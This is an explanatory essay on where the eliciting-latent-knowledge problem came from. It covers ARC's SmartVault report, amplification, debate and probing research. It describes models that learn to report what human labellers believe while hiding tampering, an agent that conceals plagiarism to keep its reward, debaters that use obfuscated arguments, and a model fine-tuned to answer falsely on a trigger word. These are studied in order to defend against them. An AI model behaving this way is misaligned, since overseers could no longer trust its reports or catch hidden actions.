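# Where the problem of eliciting latent knowledge came from: amplification research or probing studies

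## What is eliciting latent knowledge, and what is in dispute about its origin?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report what it knows, including things that the people supervising it cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the first report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research organisation. "Latent" knowledge means information that a model uses in its computations but leaves out of its outputs. People usually train models by rewarding outputs that look good to them, but a model may hold information that would change their judgment.

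It is harder to say where the problem came from. Christiano had spent years on iterated amplification and debate, two schemes for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Over the same years, machine-learning researchers were training small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of neural networks to find out what the networks represent. Either line of work could plausibly have led to ELK, and a third possible source is older than both.

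### The vault

The report's main example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the building's many actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates them.

The AI has three parts. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. A second model imitates human judgements of whether forecast footage looks good. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast scores well. The design is both useful and dangerous because nobody has to understand the chosen actions. One sequence might keep the thief out, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a convincing fake. If the two forecasts look the same, the human judges will rate them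 the same.

The predictor's computation, however, must differ between the two cases. To predict correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond after someone has tampered with it, the predictor has to track the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering in this sense. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but their informal criteria include that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact in question, and that this correlation lowers the model's loss (its error score in training). They also confine the problem to straightforward questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They exclude questions such as whether an object that an AI has assembled from scratch is really a strawberry, because people might disagree about the answer.

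More cameras would help, and the report recommends having many sensors. But it advises against relying on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all, and because the owner would be in an arms race with their own security system. It proposes asking the model instead. Engineers attach a reporter, an added part that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy cases, such as footage from when a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious, and hope that it will also answer honestly in hard cases.

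Two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of where the diamond is into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the forecast footage and the actions would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

For a case x and a question q, let t(x, q) be the answer that follows from the predictor's internal state, and let h(x, q) be the answer a person would give after seeing the footage and the actions. The direct translator outputs t and the human simulator outputs h. The training labels are human answers, so a reporter's loss measures how often it departs from h. Engineers have chosen easy cases, where the person and the predictor are both right, so t = h throughout the training set. Both reporters therefore have zero loss, and the labels give no basis for choosing between them. Mistakes in the labels favour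 the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 clips out of 1,000, the direct translator is penalised on those 10, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and still has zero loss. The reporters give different answers only where tampering is good enough to fool a person, and nobody can reliably label those cases.

The problem can also arise without cameras. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a July 2022 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, describes it in a chatbot that has learned to say whatever its questioner is most likely to believe. When asked for a superintelligent insight, the chatbot delights the questioner by replying that their outgroup causes all problems.

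### Amplification, debate and probes

Iterated amplification is a method for training models on tasks that lack a good training signal. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it for tasks such as economic policy or the security of a large computer network, where a person can neither demonstrate good performance nor recognise it soon enough to be useful. A human expert gets several copies of the current model as assistants. The expert breaks a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and the expert combines their answers. The model then trains to predict the team's answer. At first the model answers at random, so the team does no better than the expert alone. Once the model has learned to answer simple questions, the team can answer slightly harder ones, the model learns those in turn, and so on. In experiments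 on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. But a hand-written program took the expert's place, so the experiments did not test whether people can break up real problems in this way.

In the version of debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe in *AI safety via debate*, two competing models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Suppose they are asked where to go on holiday, and one says Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of any of this beforehand and needs only to follow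 one line of argument. The scheme depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. Irving and colleagues also prove that in an idealised version with perfect play, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and possibly an enormous amount of time. Researchers are still revising the rules. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium of the game leads the answering model to correct answers on almost all questions.

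Amplification and debate use AI assistance to help a human grade a model's outputs better, while a linear probe examines the model's internals. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A researcher records the activations for many inputs, labels each input with some property, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. If a is the list of activations, the probe computes softmax(Wa + b), which takes weighted sums, adds constants and converts the results to probabilities. Training changes only the weights W and the constants b, not the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which take readings without disturbing it. Its probes on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, predicted what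 each picture showed with an error rate of 99% at the input and 31% at the last block of layers measured, so the network was gradually converting the picture into a form that a linear classifier could use to identify its content.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach to two studies from 2015, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words). He also explains that a good score is evidence that a classifier can extract the property from the activations, but not evidence that the network uses it. The classifier may have picked up something other than the property the researcher had in mind. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for harmful prompts scored 99.6% on data like its training data and 29.5% on an unfamiliar collection.

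### Four claims inside one problem

ELK can be split into four separate claims, and a fair test of its origin is to check which of them a given body of work already contained. Comparing only a convenient part of the problem is less fair, because it makes a predecessor easy to find.

1. A network's internals carry information about the world.
2. Some of this information exceeds what the overseer can check. (The overseer is the human, or human with AI help, who judges or labels the model's outputs.)
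3. Training on human labels may yield a report of what humans believe instead of what the model knows.
4. A solution should work however the model represents what it knows.

The first claim is the mildest. Someone who fits a probe for parts of speech relies only on this claim, since a linguist can check every answer. The second claim introduces the difficulty of supervision, and a person can accept it without any interest in network internals. The amplification paper, for example, opens with tasks beyond human judgement and proposes to deal with them through better grading.

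The third claim is easy to confuse with the second but is more specific. It is that a particular wrong answer, the one a person would give, fits every label in the training set and looks right whenever anybody inspects it. The second claim, that overseers cannot label the hard cases, gives reason to expect only that a model's answers there will be unreliable.

The fourth claim, about what would count as success, is the most contestable. In an easy case, a single neuron might track whether the diamond is in the room, and an engineer could read it. Christiano and colleagues want a method that also works when "diamond" corresponds to an extremely complicated function of the network's activations. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest with awards of up to $50,000, therefore rejects a training strategy if there is one conceivable case in which it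 fails, even if that case may never arise in practice. ARC's researchers had found such a case for every strategy they had thought of. A researcher who studies real networks could accept the first three claims and still think this is the wrong standard.

### Three accounts of the origin

On the first account, ELK descends from amplification and debate. Christiano co-wrote both 2018 papers and the 2021 report, which discusses the two schemes directly. The report assumes, for the sake of argument, that such techniques work as well as anyone could hope, and finds that the problem remains. Christiano's interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), released less than two weeks before the report, also fits this account. He describes amplification and debate as techniques he had worked on in the past, and says that for three to six months he had mostly been thinking about models whose concepts do not match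 human ones.

The second account holds that probing research would probably have led to ELK, or something close to it, anyway. Probing researchers were already asking what networks represent. As language models improved, the argument goes, somebody would have tried to probe for a fact they did not know themselves, and would have noticed that they had no trustworthy labels to fit the probe with. The two lines of work later met. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* treats ELK as a job for linear probes, and tests them on models fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt. Christiano was looking in this direction before the ELK report came out. On AXRP, he imagined a model that forecasts video of a pleasant village, which somebody has built in front of the camera to hide a terrible future. He said he saw few credible ways to catch this other than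 progress in interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

The third account gives priority to neither. *ARC's first technical report*, the post in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It calls this closely related to ontology identification, an existing name for the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones. The earliest write-up ARC knew of was Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, published in 2011. ARC also says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment, deserve significant credit for being interested in the problem long before ARC was. On its project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, EleutherAI, a research group that works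 on probing, credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem. Both attributions can be right if ARC's version of the problem contains something the older one lacked.

The main dates are these. The day of the report's release comes from the GreaterWrong topic page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The last entry, contrast-consistent search, is a method for finding a truth-like direction in a model's activations without truth labels.

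| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | De Blanc publishes *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* |
| 2015 | Köhn, and Gupta and colleagues, train classifiers on word embeddings |
| 2016 | Alain and Bengio introduce linear probes for image networks |
| May 2018 | Irving and colleagues propose debate |
| October 2018 | Christiano and colleagues publish their paper on iterated amplification |
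| 2021 | Belinkov reviews the achievements and faults of probing |
| 2 December 2021 | AXRP releases its interview with Christiano |
| 14 December 2021 | ARC releases the ELK report |
| 15 February 2022 | ARC's prize contest closes to new proposals |
| December 2022 | The paper on contrast-consistent search appears |

### What caused it, and what would have happened anyway

Asking where the problem came from can mean asking a historical question or a counterfactual one. The historical question is what led Christiano, Cotra and Xu to write the report. The evidence is what they said about their reasons, whom they cited, and what they had been working on. The counterfactual question is whether someone would still have posed the problem if nobody had worked on amplification or debate, and if so, when and in what form. The evidence for that is indirect, and includes the questions that probing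 researchers were already asking and whether anything in their own work gave them a reason to go beyond the first claim.

The answers can differ. Suppose the report grew entirely out of amplification research, but a probing group was a year away from the same idea. Amplification would then have caused the report but would deserve only modest *counterfactual credit*, meaning credit for what would have come later, or not at all, without it. That credit would cover a year's head start and perhaps the particular form the problem took. If probing researchers had instead had no reason to worry about the third claim, because they always had labels they trusted, the head start might have been long. Form matters as well as timing, since a group could have arrived at the first three claims without ever asking for a solution that works in the worst case.

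Any probing researcher could read the report from 14 December 2021, and several later papers borrow its name for the problem. A paper from 2022 or later that describes ELK in terms of probes is therefore weak evidence that probing research would have reached the problem without the report, unless its authors can be shown to have come to the question another way. Work from before the report avoids this difficulty, but it has to be read for what its authors were asking at the time, without reading ELK back into it.

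## How did work on amplification and debate come to need what a model knows?

Much of the evidence about what led Christiano and his colleagues to ELK is in his posts about amplification. From 2016 onward he kept returning to a weakness in that scheme, which is that whoever grades a model's work has to know everything the model knows that is relevant to judging it. He tried several ways to ensure this, and each left him with a narrower problem. By June 2021 he had reached a problem very close to the one in the ELK report.

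### A picture that the overseer has never seen

Christiano described the *informed oversight* problem in the spring of 2016, before he finished his doctorate and joined OpenAI (in 2017, according to AXRP). In his example, an overseer wants an AI to make original art and rewards it for pictures that look good and original. If the AI copies a picture the overseer has never seen, the overseer cannot tell and rewards the copy as if it were original. Training therefore encourages plagiarism, even though the overseer disapproves of it and the AI has the information that would expose it.

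Christiano argued that the same trouble is less likely when the overseer makes all the decisions alone. People overlook things too, but those who reason their way to a sophisticated decision usually understand why it works. Training tries many actions and keeps the ones that score well, so it can find an action that succeeds for a reason the overseer never considered.

An obvious remedy is to make the AI explain itself. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders examines a version raised by Christiano, in which the agent chooses an action and an explanation together and is rewarded with the overseer's evaluation plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. This fails when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. Suppose an undetected copy of a picture earns 10 points, a confessed copy earns nothing, the agent's best original earns 6, and a full explanation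 adds a bonus of 3. The agent gets 9 for an original with an honest explanation, 3 for a confessed copy and 10 for a copy with no explanation, so it copies and doesn't explain. A bonus of 5 would fix this case, but to set the bonus correctly the overseer would need to know how much the agent gains by hiding things, and a very large bonus would push the agent towards whatever is easiest to explain. The other fixes Christiano considered were also forms of transparency, and none solved the problem.

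Christiano later said that amplification needs informed oversight. If the next model learns something in training that the person and their AI assistants don't know, they can't oversee it any better than the artist's overseer could oversee the artist. He also said that a solution might not resemble ordinary transparency research. The overseer has to find out which facts the model knows, which is less than fully understanding how the model works.

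Giving the overseer the same observations as the model is not enough either. Christiano later gave the example of an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. A person could read every log entry the agent reads and still miss the pattern it has learned to treat as a break-in.

These writings already contain two of the four claims that make up ELK: the agent has information about the world, and the overseer cannot check all of it. They lack the claim that training on human labels may teach a model to report what humans believe. Saunders's agent does hide facts to protect its score, but the problem there is how the overseer rewards particular actions and explanations, and nobody in the example is training a model to answer questions in general.

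### Knowing whatever the computation knows

If the overseer must know everything the agent knows, that requirement needs a definition. Christiano tried to give one in *Towards formalizing universality*, which appeared by mid-January 2019.

Let A be a system that answers questions, such as a debate or a team of people with AI assistants, and let C be a somewhat simpler computation, such as a neural network. A is *ascription universal* if it is better informed than every such C. We learn what A believes by asking it, but Christiano allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to C. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves that it expects a certain line of play to favour Black. We can also attribute beliefs based on how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for some number, and would have output 0 if the number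 had been composite, then in this sense it knows that the number is prime. A has to do at least as well as C under every reasonable way of attributing beliefs, so Christiano doesn't have to settle what C "really" believes.

"Better informed" cannot mean more accurate on every question, because even someone who learns a true fact will change a few of their estimates for the worse. Christiano therefore brings in an outside observer. Write E for the observer's expectations, E1 for A's, and E2 for the ones attributed to C. From the observer's point of view, A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

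E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)].

Under this definition, the observer keeps trusting A whatever they learn about A's and C's beliefs. If A puts the chance of rain at 70% and C puts it at 40%, an observer who hears both figures also says 70%. An observer who said 65% would be treating C as a source of information that A lacks. A reader pointed out that if the observer has just thought of a random number, A doesn't meet the definition unless A knows the number too. Christiano accepted this and hoped that a later definition would avoid the problem.

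The hard cases are computations that work well although nobody could say why. Suppose C searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels old photographs correctly, then runs that program on new ones. The program's success is evidence that its intermediate steps track something real in the photographs, so A cannot ignore them. Or suppose C makes its predictions by simulating a room atom by atom, and the room contains Alice and Bob. The simulation contains a lot of information about them, but only as facts about atoms. A would have to search for hypotheses that connect the atoms to the people, which Christiano calls "bridging" hypotheses. He hoped that this would not be much harder than finding the simulation in the first place. None of the systems he listed, including amplification combined with interpretability tools, seemed plausibly universal to him without some further mechanism.

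ELK's most contestable demand is that a solution should work however the model represents what it knows. An earlier form of this demand is clear in the post, which requires A to match *every* computation of a given complexity, including ones that reason in ways no person would recognise. The post also assumes that the model has information the overseer cannot access. But its definition assumes that A answers honestly. Christiano mentions that the method would not capture the beliefs of someone who answered dishonestly, and does not pursue the point.

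### What Alice says and what Alice thinks

Christiano (2020) took up the problem of dishonest answers in *Inaccessible Information*, dated 3 June. It begins with a model that predicts what Alice will say next. People can train and test the model by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can check that picture against the truth.

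By his definition, information is *accessible* if people can check it using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that supplies checkable information would also supply it. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next month. All other information is inaccessible. People can check what a bank statement shows, but perhaps not how much money they really have. They can check what is on a computer screen more easily than whether someone has broken into the computer.

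Christiano then compares three models. M reports only accessible facts. M* uses the same machinery to report truthfully what Alice is thinking. A third model, which he labels BAD, answers each question by predicting which answer will get the lowest loss in training. Trainers can easily tell M from M*, because M reports nothing about Alice's thoughts, but they have much more difficulty telling BAD from M*. BAD may also be simpler than M*. M can already model people and its own training process, so BAD only needs to replace the question it is asked with the question of which answer will get the lowest loss. M* needs new machinery to translate the model's representation of Alice into words. Once the model is capable enough, BAD does at least as well as M* in training, because it can predict the results of any check the trainers devise and answer honestly wherever that gets the lowest loss.

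M* corresponds to the direct translator in the later report, and BAD is close to the human simulator. BAD gives whatever answer will score well, while the human simulator gives the answer a person would believe, but these are the same answer when the training labels are human answers. So the claim that human labels may teach a model to report human beliefs had appeared by June 2020, a year and a half before the report.

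Christiano directly connects amplification to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He did not think that amplification or debate could solve alignment on their own as models became more capable, because a model would eventually have knowledge that the amplification process never produced. He told a reader that he had not become more pessimistic and was trying to pin down the hard cases for amplification. But he also thought that the difficulty was not specific to amplification, and that no existing approach had made real progress on it. In his view, amplification dealt with more obvious gaps between people and the models they train, such as gaps in speed and experience, which made the remaining difficulty easier to see. This is evidence that amplification led Christiano to the problem, but much weaker evidence that only amplification could have led someone there.

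Some of the possible responses Christiano lists don't rely on amplification. If people understood even crudely what a model was computing, they might be able to tell M* from BAD, although he knew of no concrete proposal for doing so. Training might also somehow favour the model that does less computation, which could be the honest one, because BAD has to work out the truth and then choose an output, whereas an honest model can stop after the first step. But researchers usually want training to favour models with short descriptions, and BAD's description may be shorter than the honest model's.

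### Letting people do the generalising

A month later, Christiano made a proposal that left him more optimistic. *Learning the prior* (5 July 2020) supposes that we have a dataset D of questions with known answers and want to answer a different set, D*. For example, D might be forecasts from the last few years, and D* important questions about the next few. We would usually train a network on D and apply it to D*. But many networks fit D equally well, and which one training finds depends on technical details that have little to do with what a sensible person would conclude from the data.

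If D were small, a person could read it, learn from it and answer the new questions. But D may contain billions of examples. Christiano proposed searching for a body of background material, Z, that would let a person who had never seen D predict its answers well. People then use Z to answer the questions in D*. Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano at OpenAI, described a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (online by 13 January 2021). In her example, every husky in a set of dog photographs is standing on snow. The new photographs include huskies on grass, and the people labelling them do not know the breeds.

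The algorithm of *imitative generalization* has four steps.

1. Ask people how plausible various sets of instructions Z are, and how likely a given label is for a given photograph if the instructions are right. Train one model to imitate the judgements of plausibility and another to imitate the judgements of likelihood.
2. Search for the instructions with the highest total score, log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z). The sum runs over every photograph x in D and its known label y.
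3. During the search, keep collecting human judgements about the current Z and retraining both models on them, so that the models never have to judge instructions very different from those in their training data.
4. Give the best instructions, Z*, to people and have them label a random sample of the new photographs. Train a final model on those labels and use it for the remaining photographs.

Suppose the search is choosing between "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is any picture with a white lower half". Both fit D equally well, with a log-likelihood of −5. People find the first description much more plausible, so they give it a log prior of −2 and the second a log prior of −12. The totals are −7 and −17, so the search picks the first. An ordinary network is trained without this human prior and may learn to detect snow instead.

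The scheme avoids the BAD model even though its final model still predicts what people would say. Such prediction is dangerous when the people are ignorant, but these people have Z*, which is supposed to contain whatever the data can teach, so a model that imitates them gives well-informed answers. The network also only has to generalise from a random sample of the new questions to the rest of the same set. However, readers of the original post noticed that a model that gives a catastrophic answer once in every 10N questions will probably pass a test on N of them. Christiano agreed that the scheme secures good answers only on average and that rare failures need a separate solution.

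Amplification and debate are used when Z is too long to read. Z might be a whole library about how the world works. Two models could then debate what to predict if everything in the library were true, citing short passages to a human judge. Christiano thought this could resolve the difficulty he had raised in June, which he considered one of the largest remaining conceptual obstacles for amplification and debate. It would require using them to judge how plausible Z is, as well as to answer questions.

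It is hard to choose a form for Z, because it must hold everything that a network could learn from D and people must be able to understand it. Text may be hopeless for some kinds of knowledge. Barnes imagines a blind person trying to label photographs from written instructions, which would have to explain how to find edges by doing arithmetic on pixels. She suggests that Z could instead be a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The search would then adjust the network and the notes together. A false note might still fit the data, for instance if it described a snow detector as a husky detector. People would have to catch this by noticing, from the network's structure, that the supposed husky detector takes no input from detectors for ears, tail or coat.

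Here the work on amplification came close to interpretability. Barnes notes that the idea converges with "microscope AI", a proposal in which researchers train a network, study its internals, and use what they learn without deploying it. Both ideas require that everything the network knows can be put in a form people can understand. When a reader later asked about this, Christiano replied that Z would probably have to look a lot like the weights of a neural network, and that the scheme might in some sense only restate the original problem.

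### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Meanwhile, experiments on debate had shown how much depends on knowledge that no argument can convey. In *Debate update*, a post from late 2020, Barnes and Christiano report on debates about physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong. Their stated aim was a mechanism for learning anything a model knows.

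Dishonest debaters at first used several simple tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters made a vague statement early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers introduced cross-examination. They save a copy of a model when it makes a statement, and its opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has not seen the later debate, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate could stand in for the copy.

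No change of rules stopped what Barnes and Christiano call *obfuscated arguments*. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which almost every step is true and neither debater knows which step is false. Their example is RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. An honest debater shows that the number is composite by running a reliable test. A dishonest one argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements must be false but cannot tell which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater likewise claims that the honest proof has an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano do not think this case would defeat debate, since a judge might learn that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. In the physics debates, they could see no such difference between the honest and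 dishonest arguments.

In the general form of the trick, a debater defending a false claim F chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then argues for both A and "if A then F". Exactly one of these is false: the second if A is true, and the first if A is false. The debater can split each of them in the same way, using new statements, and then split the results. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, of which exactly one is false, so a judge who checks one at random has a less than 0.1% chance of finding it.

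A judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. One honest argument from the experiments had about 30 subquestions in less than half of its tree. At the ends of the branches, the two sides disagreed by at most a few percentage points, so a judge would often have needed to be 99% sure of a step to choose correctly.

This was a setback for the hopes of 2018. The original theorem about PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and so did a later extension to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose shortest proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano now thought that if the debaters can do only polynomial work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly those with a complete proof short enough for a randomised checker to read. Amplification has a similar weakness. Someone can break a question into subquestions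 the model cannot answer, and the resulting tree may look good until somebody has expanded all of it.

Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. One was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, and the other was to find some other reason to trust what a model has learned from data. The 2025 work on prover-estimator debate is progress on the first. A prover model breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator model gives a probability for each. The prover must then pick a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. An honest estimator no longer has to find the hidden flaw, because it can give probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about where the flaw is, and a prover that can't locate the flaw either will struggle to show that those probabilities are wrong.

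The guarantee applies only to stable arguments, where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion. For example, an honest argument might need 100 independent steps, all of them true. If the estimator gives each step 99%, the whole argument has a probability of only about 37%, yet the prover cannot point to any step where the estimate is off by more than one percentage point. It is not known how many important arguments are stable, so the result does not show that obfuscation is no longer a problem in practice.

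It would not have helped with the second way forward in any case. An expert may know from years of experience that an answer is right, but be unable to give a lay judge an argument whose every step the judge can verify. Barnes told a reader that debate probably works badly for this kind of knowledge, which comes from finding patterns in data, and that imitative generalization was an attempt to fill the gap. By then the two researchers described the goal in terms very close to ELK. They thought a key step for alignment was to make models honestly tell us everything they know, and that this was hard because most incentives reward answers that sound plausible to human supervisors. On AXRP in April 2021, Barnes explained debate itself as one way to create an overseer who knows everything the model knows.

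### May to July 2021

On 28 May 2021 Christiano published a proposal that dealt only with this obstacle. In it, a model sees video of the last few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. Labellers who see what did happen supply the training answers. Christiano called the direct translator the *intended* model and the human simulator the *instrumental* model. If somebody blackmails Alice and hides it from the labellers, only the intended model reports the blackmail.

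He gave two reasons to expect the instrumental model. It fits the labellers' mistakes, which the intended model does not, and it may be simpler. To illustrate the second, he supposed that it takes a trillion bits to specify the model's picture of the world. The intended model might need another 10,000 bits to translate that picture into language, while the instrumental model might need only 1,000 to find the labellers' answers in it, because a good picture of the world already includes people who speak the language. A training process that favours short descriptions would then favour the instrumental model, whose description is 9,000 bits shorter.

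Christiano's remedy was to have the translation offset its own length by shortening the description of the rest of the network. The network first learns both ways of answering, which take 11,000 bits, and half of its picture of the world, for a total of N/2 + 11,000 bits. It then fills in the other half, but only in ways that make the two sets of answers agree on a carefully checked dataset. If just one in 2^10,000 possible ways of filling it in does that, the second stage takes 10,000 fewer bits, or N/2 − 10,000. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the instrumental model alone. To break the tie, he would add some examples in which a slower and more careful labelling process had caught a mistake by the ordinary labellers.

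He acknowledged that this required many assumptions, and said he did not know whether the problem was a minor special case of alignment or one of its core difficulties. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a 13 July post based on work with Christiano, identifies many problems with the proposal and offers patches for some.

In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021), dated 10 June, Christiano explained why he was now working on this problem directly after years of trying to avoid it. The naive strategy, which the report later tries on the vault's reporter, is to train a model on questions that people can reliably answer. If an AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, the hope is that it will tell us about the merger. Christiano had avoided this approach because he feared that it would produce the instrumental model,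 and he still thought that a solution would need something like amplification and imitative generalization. But he had come to believe that imitative generalization would itself sometimes need a neural network to translate between the model's thinking and human language. Training such a translator involves many of the same difficulties as the naive strategy.

He also had a reason unrelated to amplification. In seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, he had found that a large share of the optimists expected capable models simply to generalise honestly, and he wanted to find the simplest case in which that looked hard. The June posts therefore contain ELK's first three claims in full. In these posts, the demand that a solution work however the model represents its knowledge is still only his own working habit. He looked for cases that would defeat every approach he had,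 but had not yet made this a formal test for other people's proposals.

Three days later he stated the problem in symbols. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), S is the set of ways the world might be according to a human's understanding, and O(s) is what a person would observe if s were the case. A person who observes ω works out how likely each s is and answers the question q from those probabilities:

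HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

If such a person were asked whether there is a cat in the room, they might reply that there was one until recently but that it has probably just left. This idealised human makes no reasoning errors, so better labelling cannot improve on the answer. But the answer depends only on ω and on human concepts. An AI may describe the world in different terms and know things that these concepts leave out. If it learns to translate its observations into human terms and then reason as a person would, it loses that knowledge, but its answers still match the labels. Others had called this problem ontology identification.

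*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a week's work with Christiano on part of this problem, using a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The aim was to find an algorithm that still works when the easiest thing for an AI to learn is to translate its model of the world into the human one before answering. The post now has a note that ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge has made it obsolete, which is unusually direct evidence that the report continued this work.

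## What does the 2021 report say, and where does it say the problem came from?

By the summer of 2021, Christiano was working on the problem and routinely looked for cases in which each proposed solution would fail. In the ELK report that December, he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu made this practice into a game with rules and used it to reject nine training strategies. They also explained in a few sentences how they had come to work on the problem. Those sentences are the most direct evidence about its origin, but they are hard to interpret without the surrounding argument.

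### The builder and the breaker

One player, the builder, proposes a way to train the reporter, the part of the AI that answers questions. The other, the breaker, describes a possible world in which that training might go wrong, including how the predictor works internally. The builder then says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder may object that the breaker's world is implausible or contradictory, and may ask for more detail. If the objection succeeds, the breaker needs a new counterexample; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. Christiano and colleagues hoped to finish with a strategy that nobody could break on paper, which would then be worth testing. Failing that, they hoped for a counterexample that defeated every strategy and made them doubt that the problem has a solution.

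To win, the breaker needs a case in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly false answer, and knows that the answer is false. All three conditions hold if the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond because it expects someone to swap in a convincing fake, and the reporter says that the diamond is still in the room.

The breaker's world does not have to be likely. Christiano and his co-authors feared that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also thought that this strict standard could speed up research, because people can try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

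In the main test case, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. One variable might be whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on some wire. The predictor fixes the known variables (the footage so far and the planned actions), works out how probable each combination of the others is, and uses those probabilities to predict the rest of the footage. The people who label the training data reason with a different Bayes net.

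For example, the predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what occupies it. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the points that contain diamond and reports the matching value of the person's variable. The human simulator copies only the footage and the actions into the person's net and infers the rest.

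No real network is this tidy, but Christiano and colleagues argue that one could be, so a strategy meant to work in every case must work in this one. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train.

### Giving the labellers more knowledge

Training on easy cases fails because the labels record only what an observer would think. The builder first tries to improve the labels.

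Suppose an operator runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the footage. The camera's software has 100 discoverable flaws. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that there was no tampering. A reporter that simulates this observer gets a training question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

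The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for all 100 flaws. This observer will find flaw 9, because the operator's plan contains only ideas a person can have. The reporter will fail later, when the vault's AI uses an idea nobody has had. For instance, the AI might exploit an undiscovered fact about transistors to corrupt memory under conditions that look harmless. A human operator could not have planned that attack, so the training data has no deliberate examples of it.

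If people lack some of the predictor's knowledge, perhaps AI assistants trained by amplification or debate could help them catch up by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results. The operator could then plan attacks that use the new knowledge, and label them correctly. Christiano and colleagues accept that there may be no safe way to train such assistants. But for the sake of argument they "assume the best" and suppose that the assistants do science as well as their abilities and resources allow, and describe the results honestly.

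The breaker answers that science may be too slow. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, makes huge numbers of small adjustments in whatever direction lowers the loss, while people doing science change their picture of the world in ways they understand. There is no particular reason to expect the two to learn the same things with the same resources. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and training a model that also explains why each protein folds as it does could be far more expensive. In that case, the bad reporter simulates a person with the best understanding that science could provide on the available budget. Its answers look right throughout training, but it misses any attack that relies on knowledge beyond that person's understanding.

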